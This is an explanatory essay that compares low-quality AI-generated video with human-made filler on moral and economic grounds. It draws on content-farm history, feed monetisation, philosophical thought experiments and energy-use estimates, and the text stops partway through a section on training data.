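# Is low-quality AI-generated video morally and economically equivalent to low-quality human-made video?

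## What filler video is and how platforms distribute and pay for it

Filler video is low-effort video that people make mainly to collect views or advertising money. A slideshow of stock photographs under a flat voiceover can be filler, and so can a clip generated from a text prompt. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook carry large amounts of both. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes an AI-generated melodrama with 186.5 million views. In the 60-second video, a poor ginger cat with human fingers saves up for a ring but loses his partner to a rich white cat.

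People who dislike filler video disagree about whether the use of AI is part of what is wrong with it. The equivalence claim holds that making filler with AI deserves the same moral judgement, and has the same economic effects, as making filler of the same quality by hand. Critics answer that AI changes how much filler there is, how often it fools people and who gets paid.

### What "slop" means

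AI filler is usually called "AI slop", and "slop" was an insult before AI generators existed. Li and Banks found that through the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan used the word for human-made films they thought lazy and interchangeable.

The programmer Simon Willison helped attach the word "slop" to AI. *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) defines it as material that someone generates mindlessly, does not review, and thrusts on people who never asked for it. Willison's example is a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Dictionaries focus on quality and quantity rather than the publisher's conduct. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year, defines it as "digital content of low quality" that AI produces, "usually in quantity" (Fortune, 2025). Cambridge Dictionary's definition is similar but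 says "especially" where AI made the content, so human-made content can also be slop.

These definitions classify some videos differently. If someone generates a beautiful clip and posts it to a million strangers without watching it first, the clip is slop by Willison's definition but probably not by Merriam-Webster's. Willison's definition also fits poorly with the idea that AI is the problem, because a person with a camera can push unchecked rubbish at strangers too. Without the word "generated", the definition would be a complaint about junk mail. That is roughly how Willison arrived at it, since the post models "slop" on "spam".

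Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will ever separate slop cleanly from everything else. They propose three features that most AI slop shares, as members of a family share a nose:

- Superficial competence: the thing looks as if it took skill, but has little substance or intent underneath, like a work memo with good grammar and no point.
- Asymmetric effort: the AI version takes far less work than the same output would take without AI.
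- Mass producibility: makers can turn it out in bulk, for a system that carries it to a mass audience.

The paper also defends slop as an answer to real demand. Plenty of human work looks competent but has no substance, and people have mass-produced such work for a long time. Human filler cannot meet the criterion of asymmetric effort, however, because the definition specifies AI. That criterion is probably the best starting point for arguing that AI filler is worse for a reason beyond taste.

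The meaning of "AI slop" remains in dispute. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports that 20 researchers, journalists, advocates and company staff met at Columbia University and did not reach a consensus definition. For a comparison with human filler, it is enough to define AI slop as filler generated by AI.

### Demand Media, a content farm with human writers

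Companies were mass-producing human-made filler well before generative AI, mostly as text. A content farm publishes huge quantities of cheap material designed to rank well in search engines and sells advertising beside it. A famous example was Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow.

Daniel Roth, who covered the company for *Wired*, told WNYC Studios how the company produced one article. Software identified "cake" and "butterfly" as words that people were searching for, that advertisers paid well for and that few pages contained together. For eight cents each, one proofreader turned the search terms into a headline and a second changed it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer then wrote the article as fast as possible for $15, and a copy editor went over it for $2.50, bringing the total cost to less than $18.

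Videos paid better, typically $30 each, according to Pepitone (2011) in *Demand Media shares soar 33% in IPO*. CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* quotes the company's stock-market filing, which lists more than 10,000 freelancers and an average of over 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010. At those rates, a day's output cost something like $100,000. Roth called Demand the largest single publisher of content to YouTube, where its videos had almost a billion views. He thought some of the items were worthless, some pretty good and none great.

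Investors valued Demand at nearly $1.9 billion at the close of its first day of trading, in January 2011, when the New York Times Company was worth $1.56 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011). Demand's chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, rejected the label "content farm" and said that "each article is actually touched by 14 humans". If Roth's prices still held, those 14 people shared $18 per article, so each can have spent only a short time on it.

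A month later, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a ranking change that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and pushed down sites that copied others, added little value or were "just not very useful". The announcement named no company. In April Google (2011) extended the change to all English-language users and, in some cases, began to consider which sites people had blocked. Demand's visitors fell from 75.5 million in January to just under 57 million in July, and its share price fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. The company removed thousands of redundant articles, required its writers to have subject expertise and halved its spending on cheap how-to pieces.

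Some visitors came back, but the recovery did not last. The Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* reports that eHow had 46.3 million US visitors in September 2013, down from 70.5 million in March 2011. Google probably did not cause the whole decline, since readers were also moving to phones and social networks, as Rosenblatt pointed out. But Google did sharply reduce human-made filler with a rule about quality that applied regardless of who or what had written a page.

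### Video generators and faceless channels

Demand had to pay a person for every item. Video generators removed most of that cost. In 2025 Google built its Veo 3 model into YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short clips, and OpenAI released Sora 2, which is now defunct. Tools like these turn a brief typed description into a finished clip.

Weedon and colleagues describe a 17-year-old in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, who learned from YouTube tutorials and made everything on a phone with Sora 2. The teenager tried motivational videos, then a rain of whales, a man turning into a snake and lions attacking pedestrians in Paris, to see what would become popular. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes the same general strategy of generating clips in bulk and hoping that a few catch on. A children's channel called JoJo Funland has published up to 50 new videos a day, while Demand's freelancers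 each averaged about one item every two days. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the size of the change, because most of the freelancers presumably had other work and a channel can have several people behind it.

Generated clips suit "faceless" channels, whose creators never appear on screen. Metricool's *How to Start a Faceless YouTube Channel in 2026*, a guide from a company that sells social-media tools, lists voiceover, animation, stock footage, screen recordings and AI-generated visuals as the usual ingredients. AI is one option among several, and someone who narrates over screen recordings also runs a faceless channel. Still, people confuse faceless channels with AI-generated ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that human creators who stay off camera complain that YouTube's action against slop penalises them too.

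### How a feed works and how views become money

Demand wrote for people who had typed a question into a search engine, whereas a recommended feed picks videos without being asked. It uses engagement ranking, in which software estimates how likely each user is to watch, like, share or comment on each of many videos, and puts the most promising ones first. The software then records what the user did and adjusts its next estimates. Li and Banks point out that liking or sharing a generated cat video therefore counts as a request for more of them. Users can press a "Not interested" button, but research they cite suggests that it often seems to do little. The feed matters a great deal to makers of short clips. In Metricool's sample of about 800,000 YouTube videos, more than six in ten unpaid views came from the Shorts feed.

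The money comes mostly from advertisers, who pay the platform to show their ads with the videos, typically at a price per thousand views. The platform passes a share to the channels that qualify. Weedon and colleagues give rough YouTube rates of $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, so makers everywhere have a reason to aim at Americans. Li and Banks report that TikTok's rewards programme requires at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. McClure (2026) reports in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that YouTube allows AI-generated videos under specific rules, and that some creators go unpaid. Even a large audience may earn a maker little. The teenager in Ouagadougou eventually made a fake news clip about a coup in France, which drew over 12 million views on Facebook and earned €7. At the American YouTube rate, that many views would bring in at least $60,000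 of advertising.

Under this system, lower production costs can make it profitable to publish clips that rarely succeed. Suppose one clip in a hundred catches on and earns its maker $1,000, and the other 99 earn nothing. The average clip then earns $10. A maker who spends $30 on each, as Demand did, loses $20 a clip and soon stops. A maker who spends 30 cents on each makes a profit of $9.70 a clip and has reason to produce more. This is true even if both makers' clips are equally bad and earn the same amount per view.

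### What "equivalent" can mean

The claim that AI filler and human filler are equivalent may be moral, about whether the makers do wrong and how badly, or economic, about what filler costs, what it earns and who bears the losses. Either claim can involve a single-video comparison, between an AI video and a human video that is alike in every other respect, or an aggregate comparison, between everything AI filler does to a platform and everything human filler does.

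Participants at the Columbia meeting drew the same distinction, separating harms that can be traced to a particular item from harms that build up across a whole system. Weedon and colleagues warn that the conclusion can change depending on whether one assesses single items or the whole system. One of their metaphors is plastic, which is trivial as a single piece but harmful as it accumulates.

Suppose a woman films her cat pushing a glass off the kitchen counter and uploads the poorly lit, fifteen-second clip for the views. A man types a sentence into a video generator and uploads a clip of the same length, with the same joke and equally poor light. He labels it as AI, so nobody thinks the cat is real, and viewers enjoy both clips slightly and equally.

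If we compare one of his clips with one of hers, it is hard to say why his is worse. Viewers of either clip give up fifteen seconds for a small laugh. At the rates above, 10,000 American views would bring in $50 to $70 of advertising for either clip. His could even be morally better if the woman startled her cat to get the shot, since he made his without frightening an animal.

Suppose both of them continue for a year. She depends on the cat, so one usable clip a day, or 365 in total, would be a good rate. At JoJo Funland's top rate of 50 a day, he uploads 18,250. Each of his clips may be as harmless as hers, but together they cause much more congestion, meaning the extra searching, checking and skipping that each added item causes for everyone who uses the feed. How much more depends on how many of his clips the ranking shows to people, and it need not be fifty times as much.

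His AI-generated clip can be morally no worse than her human-made one even if his total output burdens the platform and its users far more. It is harder to say whether he wrongs anyone through that total when no single upload does, and comparing volumes doesn't settle the question. Human producers can also have the larger output. Demand Media, which used thousands of freelancers to produce 5,700 items a day, would have far outproduced him.

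## The argument for judging AI and human filler alike

The man's generated cat clip seems no worse than the woman's filmed one, since viewers of either get the same fifteen seconds and the same small laugh. People who accept the equivalence claim think that this verdict holds for filler in general. Most of them write essays and blog posts and do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

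1. What matters morally about a video is what it does to people.
2. Two videos with the same content do the same things to people.
3. Therefore, if two videos have the same content, it makes no moral difference that AI made one of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether both premises are true depends on who counts as "people". If only viewers count, premise 2 is plausible, because a viewer gets nothing from a video except its pictures, sound and labels, but premise 1 leaves out everyone who isn't watching, such as a film-maker who loses work. If everyone counts, premise 1 is hard to deny, but premise 2 looks doubtful, because two identical clips can have different effects on people who never see either. A reader can easily accept both premises by taking "people" to mean everyone in premise 1 and only viewers in premise 2.

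The argument also covers only moral equivalence, not economic equivalence, because clips that have the same effects on viewers can cost very different amounts to make.

### Human filler before AI

Seth Godin, who writes about marketing, makes this argument briefly in *AI slop* (2026), on Seth's Blog. He read two pages of a science-fiction novel whose author boasted of writing all 400 pages without AI. He found the writing overwrought and the dialogue banal, so he called the book slop. Godin would rather ask who approved a work than who made it.

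In *The Idea of "AI Slop" Is Slop*, an essay for The Philosophical Salon, Francesco D'Isa argues that most human work has always been mediocre, and that the art in museums is the small part that people kept valuing. The essay's examples span some two thousand years. Roman workshops turned out marble Aphrodites and Apollos with standard features to decorate villas and baths. Painters of ex-votos, small panels that give thanks for a rescue, followed a template of danger, divine help and a handwritten note. Copyists sold the same views of Venice to one wealthy tourist after another. D'Isa therefore thinks critics apply a double standard when they call a cliché "convention" if a human artist repeats it and "corruption" if a machine does.

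Educated people have been rude about human-made filler for centuries, which suggests that critics never went easy on humans and counts against that accusation. D'Isa also recounts how art dealers in 1860s Munich used "kitsch" as slang for cheap sentimental paintings, all made by people. In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes Grub Street, the part of London where poor writers of the early 1700s produced pamphlets, satires and sensational stories for whoever would buy them. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 made "grubstreet" a synonym for "mean production". This history still supports the equivalence claim, which requires only that AI and human filler be judged alike, however harshly.

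Béchard is more interested in what the bad work led to. Johnson worked in Grub Street when he was young, and Jonathan Swift and Daniel Defoe wrote for the same market. By 1908, about 8,000 nickelodeons (storefront cinemas that charged five cents) were running shows nonstop. Many of the films were bad, but they built up the film industry and helped immigrants learn English. Martin Scorsese and Francis Ford Coppola later trained on cheap B-movies.

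When nineteenth-century newspaper editors had a few inches of space left to fill, they took a recipe or a bit of trivia from another paper, reworded it slightly and printed it. This filler was usually dull and more or less true, but papers also copied more sensational stories. Wright recounts in *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think* that the *New York Sun* announced in 1835 that an astronomer had seen unicorns and bat-winged humanoids on the moon, and other papers copied the story, mostly without credit.

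Some of the closest parallels to AI filler are only a few years old. In a post that Belshaw quotes in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, the computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro writes that generative AI "did not invent content farming". Horta Ribeiro recalls channels where a mechanical voice reads a Reddit story while somebody plays the mobile game Subway Surfers, others that narrate an old film in twelve parts, and dozens that crush objects in a hydraulic press for millions of views.

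Horta Ribeiro also objects to the criterion of asymmetric effort because the baseline for comparison is unclear. Phone cameras, filters and automatic captions all made it easier to produce something that looks competent, yet people don't usually call a clip slop because its maker used an editing app. A time traveller who took GPT-5.4 back to 2019 could probably win prizes with prose that readers now find irritating. The gap in effort therefore depends on the date from which one measures it, which is a good reason not to use it as a permanent definition. But this objection doesn't make the gap any smaller today, when a maker can choose between an afternoon with a camera and a minute with a generator.

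These examples establish that people can make filler without AI. They are little evidence of how much harm AI filler does, and the writers who collect them are fairly careful about that. D'Isa grants that AI accelerates overproduction. Horta Ribeiro thinks the change in incentives matters and objects mainly to the name "AI slop". Béchard writes that slop now costs almost nothing to make, while it takes up everyone else's attention and leaves them in doubt. Dazed quotes the musician Daniel Lopatin's remark that slop is "not particular to AI", but adds that generators let people make it very fast and on a mass scale. MINT Lab's literature review *AI Slop* argues against D'Isa that Grub Street's writers still faced the costs of paper, typesetting and distribution. The history does support the defenders on the narrower question of whether one generated video is worse than one equally bad human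 video.

### Unmet demand and the kitsch analogy

Kommers, Duede and their co-authors argue that AI filler does some good, which goes further than excusing it. They say people want more content than humans can supply. The world has plenty of videos in total, but any particular person would happily watch some that nobody has made because too few others would watch them to cover the cost. Economists use the term "optimum product diversity" for the balance between what such variety is worth to consumers and what it costs to produce.

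Suppose a Welsh-language video about repairing one model of 1970s sewing machine would be worth five cents to each of 400 people, or $20 in total. Making it for the $30 that Demand Media typically paid would waste $10. Making it for 30 cents would leave people $19.70 better off in total, even if the narration is flat and the pictures are ugly.

This defence is hard to reconcile with the equivalence claim. If AI supplies videos that no human could afford to make, AI filler and human filler have different economic effects, and in the Welsh case the effects of AI filler are better.

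Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply directly to the paper in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*. They begin with its main example, a child who would love a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear. A generator can make the video without anyone having to persuade the father to dance. Nishal and colleagues point out that a private video for one child is hardly mass-produced content for a feed. The child also has a particular joke in mind, whereas the paper defines slop partly by its lack of communicative intent, meaning that nobody is trying to express anything with it. It is also unclear whether the father agreed. The dancing-father video is therefore not slop by the paper's own definition, though the sewing-machine video would still be a valid example.

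Their next objection is that demand for filler does not arise naturally. Platforms create some of the appetite for more videos by designing their interfaces to keep people watching, and Nishal and colleagues doubt that this appetite deserves the same weight as authentic demand. The objection applies to premise 1, or at least to the version that measures what a video does for people by whether they watch it, and it is a sound warning about that measure. But people got used to watching human-made videos of hydraulic presses through the same feeds that got them watching AI-generated cats. Manufactured demand therefore lowers the value of both kinds of filler and gives no reason to rank the AI kind lower.

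Kommers and colleagues also compare AI slop with kitsch. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg attacked kitsch as formulaic and mechanical, and said it fed on real culture. He singled out Norman Rockwell's pictures and the popular songs of Tin Pan Alley. Rockwell now has a museum, and people call the songs the Great American Songbook. People who insist that AI slop is uniquely malignant are repeating what Greenberg said about kitsch.

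Nishal and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could be used to defend spam and clickbait. Critics were wrong to dismiss some things and right to dismiss others, so a defender of AI slop has to explain why it belongs in the first group, with Rockwell's work. They think three conditions allowed critics to change their minds about kitsch: its makers worked in relation to recognised artistic standards, audiences shared the same objects, and people engaged with those objects over many years. They argue that AI slop meets none of these conditions because it lacks communicative intent, caters to individuals and takes no effort to produce.

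The point about spam seems to rule out treating the analogy as proof. The three conditions are less convincing when applied to feeds. The melodrama about the poor ginger cat had 186.5 million views, so it clearly counts as a shared object, and its plot borrows from older love stories much as kitsch borrowed from painting. Nobody can yet know whether people will care about it in thirty years.

Lack of intent is also a doubtful way to separate AI filler from human filler. Jiaru Tang and colleagues studied people who make viral AI videos in China. In a report on the study by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, Tang says that creativity "doesn't disappear" but shifts towards testing and optimising clips for the platforms' algorithms. Skill at attracting viewers is different from having something to express, but the freelancer who wrote about butterfly cakes for $15 probably had nothing to express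 either.

In any case, the equivalence claim does not need the kitsch analogy. AI filler and human filler could be equally worthless.

Nishal and colleagues list harms to people who aren't watching, which pose a more serious challenge to premise 2 if "people" includes everybody. Generating video uses electricity, and a large number of clips might shift an election even if no single clip manipulates anyone. D'Isa offers a partial reply on energy, which is that high-end 3D rendering, a few hours of streaming or a gaming session can use as much as a complex generative run. A human-made animation might therefore use no less energy than a generated one. This doesn't answer the worry about elections, which depends on the total number of clips.

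### The bare-difference test

The comparison of the two cat clips uses a method that the philosopher James Rachels made famous in a debate about medicine. Many doctors believed that they were allowed to let a dying patient die but must never kill one. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) compared two cases that differ only in that one person kills and the other lets someone die, to test whether killing is worse in itself.

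In a thought experiment by Rachels, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones stands to gain in the same way and goes into the bathroom to drown his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head under if necessary. Rachels thought neither man behaved better than the other, and concluded that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die has no moral importance.

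Rachels explained that the cases have to match exactly, because otherwise some other difference might be responsible for the verdict. He also warned against confusing whether killing is worse in itself with whether most actual killings are worse than most cases of letting die. Most actual killings are worse, but that is because of things like the killer's motive.

The cat clips are a matched pair of this kind, and changing only the origin doesn't seem to change the verdict. Rachels's warning applies here too. Someone who sees AI video mostly in fake news clips, or on channels that upload fifty times a day, may come to think badly of AI origin itself when the fakery and mass uploading deserve the blame.

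Philosophers have questioned whether the cases of Smith and Jones really match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an objection by Scott Hill, which is that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, whereas Smith had no chance merely to let the boy die. Hill adds a man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway. That man seems worse than either of the others, which suggests that the difference between killing and letting die matters after all. The equivalent for filler would be a man who could film his own cat pushing a glass off the counter but generates the video with AI instead. This is odd but hardly seems wrong, so the equivalence claim passes Hill's test.

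Frances Kamm's test is harder. Kamm asks whether we could impose the same loss on both men, and thinks that if killing one of them would bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Two acts judged "equally bad" may therefore still differ morally. Suppose a server is failing and an engineer can rescue only one of the cat clips. Many people would probably rescue the woman's, because it took her an afternoon to make and the man only had to write a sentence. But they would probably also favour a clip that took her an afternoon over one that took her ten seconds. Their preference is based on effort, and AI affects it only by saving effort.

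### Kagan's objection

Even if the cat clips are morally equal, AI origin may still matter in other videos. A factor can matter in some settings and not in others, so one matched pair cannot show that it never matters. Shelly Kagan objected to this kind of inference in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988).

Other pairs of cases give the opposite result for killing and letting die. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard imagines a rescue worker who is driving two injured people to hospital when a boulder starts rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If the worker stops to save Charlie, the other two will die, so the worker may drive on. In the second case, the boulder is blocking the road, and the worker can get past only by pushing it towards Charlie. Pushing it seems clearly wrong, although Charlie dies and the other two live in both cases. Because this pair conflicts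 with Smith and Jones, neither pair can settle on its own whether the distinction matters.

Kagan thought the mistake was treating moral factors as amounts that we add up. If AI origin added the same amount of badness to every video, and the cat clips showed that this amount was zero, it would be zero for all videos. But the factors might multiply instead. Suppose AI origin triples whatever harm a video does. A fake medical tip that does 10 units of harm when a person makes it would do 30 when AI makes it. A harmless cat clip would stay at zero, so comparing harmless clips could never reveal the tripling.

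Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains what is wrong with the simple version of adding. It requires the value of two facts together to equal the sum of their separate values:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

If Y is X again, this becomes v(X) = 2v(X), so every fact has a value of zero, which is absurd. This happens because the rule counts any overlap between the facts twice. Brown's corrected rule avoids this, and it allows a fact's contribution to vary with the other facts present. It is compatible, for instance, with Kant's view that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. So even someone who thinks that values add up isn't justified in assuming that AI origin makes the same difference in every video.

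Premise 2 is false for news footage, because its origin matters. Footage of a collapsed bridge gives drivers a reason to take another road, but a generated clip with exactly the same picture does not, even if it is honestly labeled. A defender of the argument can reply that a human animator's picture of the bridge would be just as useless. The relevant difference is whether a camera recorded the event, not whether a human or an AI made the video.

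Low quality may also hide a difference between AI and human videos. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's remark that failing to taste the difference between two wines mixed with green persimmon juice doesn't show that the wines are the same. If a painter spent years on 7,200 oil paintings and turned them into a ten-minute film, and someone else got an identical film from a prompt, most people would admire the painter more, although both films would affect viewers in the same way. Nobody put much skill into either cat clip, so comparing them can't reveal this kind of difference.

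Kagan's objection succeeds against anyone who uses the cats to argue that AI origin never matters. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that origin makes no moral difference to harmless, honestly labelled filler.

### Objections about process and character

The critic Mike Pepi rejects premise 1. In *Toward Slop Materialism*, he replies to people who say "we've always had human slop" that they look only at the finished product and ignore the process. Sitcoms, muzak and penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian serials) resembled slop because people made them quickly and in bulk, but no model took over any of the thinking. Pepi would count any use of a generative model as slop. He thinks a human hand alone makes a painting by Bob Ross, the television painter whose landscapes followed a formula, "infinitely more worthy of consideration".

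Photographers also leave things to chance, as Pepi acknowledges, but they know roughly what range of results to expect. Someone who prompts a model lets it determine composition, timing and many smaller details without knowing what it will produce.

The film made from oil paintings suggests Pepi is right that people care how others make things, and premise 1 leaves that out. But the rule against any use of AI is too strict. D'Isa, whose first language isn't English, used AI for help with the English of the essay in The Philosophical Salon, so the essay is slop by Pepi's test, regardless of its arguments. Suppose also that the woman's clip came from a doorbell camera that happened to catch the cat. She chose neither the framing nor the moment, yet on Pepi's account her clip deserves more consideration than one whose maker rewrote a prompt forty times. Even if Pepi is right about that, the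 AI clip can deserve less of a critic's attention without its maker having wronged anybody.

Thai Vo-Nhu bases an objection on character. In *The Thief of Virtue*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Vo-Nhu compares generative AI to the "Village Worthy", a type of person Confucius despised. The Village Worthy observes every custom, says the right things and is popular, but has no convictions. Unlike an ordinary hypocrite, he has no bad self to hide behind his good manners. Confucius called him the "thief of virtue" because, Vo-Nhu explains, he passes off a counterfeit so persuasive that the community loses sight of real virtue.

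Vo-Nhu gives the example of a writer who used funeral-industry software to draft a parent's death notice. The AI added that the parent had found joy in "the gentle keys of her piano", though she had never owned or played one. Vo-Nhu also considers the objection that AI is only a tool, and that nobody blames a pen for a forgery, and answers that AI, unlike a pen, supplies some of the false words itself.

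The death notice is a good counterexample to premise 1. If no mourner noticed the mistake, the invented piano might do no harm, yet there would still be something wrong with it. But the equivalence claim could hold without that premise. If a hurried funeral home employee had made up the same piano, it would have been just as bad, and Confucius too was complaining about a human being. To show that AI origin matters in itself, Vo-Nhu would need a case in which a careless person and an AI produce the same false sentence and only the AI's is objectionable. The objection is even weaker against the man's cat clip, which is honestly labeled and does not imitate grief or any other virtue.

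The MINT Lab review describes a related complaint, Cory Doctorow's notion of "nonconsensual slopping", in which someone sends AI output to strangers without reviewing it and leaves them to do that work unpaid. The criticism is fair but, like Willison's definition of slop, it also applies to unchecked human work. AI does make the offence easier to commit, because the man could upload fifty clips without watching any of them, while the woman could hardly film her cat without seeing what it did.

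### Differences that the cat clips leave out

The two cat clips match in ways that real videos often don't. AI filler could be worse in practice because of any of the following differences, even if AI origin has no moral importance in itself:

- Making: prompting and filming may use other people's work, energy or animals differently.
- Deception: he labelled his clip. Many viewers would take an unlabelled one for a recording of a real cat.
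- Volume: the comparison takes one clip from each of them, however many more he could make.
- Distribution: both clips reached the same audience. A real feed might show one of them to far more people.
- Pay: both clips earned the same amount. On a real platform, money that goes to him might otherwise have gone to her.

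## Comparing one AI video with one human-made video

The two cat clips cost almost nothing to make and harmed nobody. But much human-made filler harms someone before anyone watches it, and AI-generated filler has downsides that don't appear on screen. A fair comparison therefore has to cover how people make a video as well as how viewers react to it.

### Harm during filming

Some people stage animal rescues by putting a kitten or puppy in danger, for instance beside a python, and then filming themselves saving it. YouTube's rules forbid this.

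Li and Banks found Reddit users complaining about similar stories in AI videos, such as distressed puppies on train tracks and kittens going into a blender. These may be as nasty to watch as a staged rescue filmed with a real animal. But if the plot and the effect on viewers are the same, the filmed video is clearly worse, because its maker terrified the animal.

The same goes for children. The couple behind the YouTube channel DaddyOFive filmed "pranks" on their own children. In one, they splashed disappearing ink on a carpet and screamed at a boy for making the mess. A Maryland court sentenced both parents to five years' probation for child neglect in 2017. With an AI generator, they could have made the same video without making a real boy cry. Even on a kind family channel, a three-year-old cannot agree to let millions of strangers watch a tantrum, and a generated family avoids that problem.

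It is less clear that AI eliminates badly paid work. Demand Media's freelancers earned little per article, but the teenager in Ouagadougou earned even less from a clip that drew millions of views. AI companies also rely on pieceworkers. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling disturbing text for OpenAI.

The cruelty in these cases comes from what particular people did to get their footage. Most filming involves no cruelty, and the woman whose cat pushes a glass off the counter has wronged nobody. So these cases show that a human-made video can be worse than its AI twin, but not that filming is generally worse than generating.

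### Energy

The most familiar complaint about making videos with AI is that it wastes electricity. Generating video does take far more than generating text or a still picture, and Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) explain why in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*. A typical generator starts with random noise and cleans it up over dozens of steps. It treats the clip as a set of small patches, each covering a bit of the picture for a few frames, and at every step it compares each patch with every other. For the model they studied most closely, the number of patches is

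(1 + frames/4) × (height/16) × (width/16)

with height and width in pixels. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 720 × 1280 has about 76,000 patches, which makes nearly six billion pairs. Doubling the length roughly doubles the patches and quadruples the pairs, so a clip that is twice as long can take up to four times the energy. Doubling the number of clean-up steps only doubles it.

This is why published figures for "one AI video" differ so much. Delavande and colleagues ran seven freely available models at their default settings. The lightest used 0.14 watt-hours (Wh) to make 16 small frames, while the heaviest ran for half an hour and used 415 Wh. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured between about 7 and 322 Wh per video in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, counting only the graphics processors.

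Commercial services run more efficiently than research code, but they also use energy on idle machines, cooling and training. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical clip in 2026 takes 24 Wh of processor energy and about 100 Wh in total, enough to run a two-kilowatt kettle for three minutes. They estimate the year's emissions at 124,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that combines the warming effects of different gases) for 7.16 billion clips, or about 17 grams a clip. Their high estimate for emissions is 17 times their low one, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows which power grids they use.

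IPA's *Dealing with the environmental impact of AI on advertising production* reports a higher figure. Users of AdGreen's carbon calculator, which measures emissions from making adverts, logged 56 tonnes for nearly 400,000 AI videos, or about 140 grams each, even though the calculator leaves out training. The advertisers may have made longer or sharper clips. A working figure between 17 and 140 grams per video seems reasonable, and a maker who generates forty versions before choosing one should count all forty.

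Whether the woman or the man does more damage to the climate depends almost entirely on whether she takes the car. Her phone uses a few hundredths of a watt-hour to record fifteen seconds. If she waits four hours for the cat to misbehave, with the phone drawing five watts throughout, it uses 20 Wh, still much less than the man uses. BAFTA albert's *Accelerate 2025* (2025), a report from the British screen industry's sustainability body, gives figures for a family petrol car that work out at about 170 grams of emissions a kilometre. At that rate, if the cat belongs to a friend and she drives over to film it, her clip has the larger footprint after 100 to 800 metres.

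Professional shoots emit much more. The IPA article describes how Terre di Sanvito, an Italian food brand, remade one of its filmed commercials frame for frame with AI. The original emitted 2.18 tonnes and the remake 0.13 tonnes, about a seventeenth as much. The comparison is close to ideal because the two versions were meant to look the same, but it covers only one advert and the figures come from a presentation. The original's emissions do look normal for a small shoot. AdGreen's review of 515 advertising projects found an average of 2.2 tonnes per shoot day, according to Creative Salon. If the man uploads 18,250 clips a year and keeps every one he generates, he emits between 0.3 and 2.6 tonnes a year, at most slightly more than an average shoot day.

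Comparing AI clips with professional television favours AI, but television is a poor stand-in for low-quality human-made video. BAFTA albert's members reported average emissions of 15.3 tonnes for each hour of programming in 2024. That is 34 kilograms for eight seconds, about 2,000 times the footprint of a generated clip. But about two-thirds of the industry's emissions came from travel and hotels, and people who make filler don't fly crews to distant locations. The figure also varies a lot among broadcasters. CBC/Radio-Canada reports an average of 2.1 tonnes an hour for 55 of its own productions.

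The comparison also depends on what the maker would otherwise have done. A generated advert saves emissions if the firm cancels its shoot. The teenager in Ouagadougou would never have filmed lions on the streets of Paris, so that clip replaced nothing and its emissions were extra. Coignion and colleagues warn that professionals, too, often add generated clips to filmed footage instead of filming less. Most AI filler probably adds emissions, because people make it when filming would cost too much.

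Coignion and colleagues' estimate of emissions from all the world's specialised video generators is lower than the 174,437 tonnes that productions, most of them British television, reported to BAFTA albert for 2024. The generators' emissions may not stay lower. In their model, emissions rise 74-fold by 2030 if the number of clips grows about thirteenfold and the clips also get longer and sharper. If people keep making the same number and kind of clips, emissions fall by about two-fifths as the hardware improves. But for one clip made now, energy use is a minor concern and gives no general reason to prefer the human version.

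### Other people's work and faces

The man's generator was trained on videos that other people made. *Why Sora failed*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, explains that the owners of YouTube, TikTok and the Chinese app Kwai had an advantage in building video models because they train on the new video that users upload, about 1,000 terabytes a day. OpenAI had to make deals with companies such as Shutterstock and Disney. The woman's cat video may well have been used to train the model that made the man's, though nobody asked her permission except in the terms she clicked through when she opened her account.

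Defenders of AI reply that people learn from one another's videos too, and the woman has surely watched other cats knock things off counters. But picking up an idea is different from using millions of recordings to build a product that competes with the people who made them. Anyone who thinks building such a product without their consent is wrong has a moral objection to the man's clip that doesn't apply to hers.

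How much this counts against him is harder to say. The company trained the model once, and one more clip takes nothing further from her. Like someone who buys a cheap shirt from a factory that didn't pay for its cotton, he helps in a very small way to make the practice profitable. The objection wouldn't apply if he used a model trained only on licensed footage, so it is an objection to how the company got its material.

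Low-quality human-made videos often copy more from any one person than AI-generated videos do, and they copy more directly. People who retell an old film in twelve parts use footage from the film itself, and many others download a popular clip and upload it again as their own.

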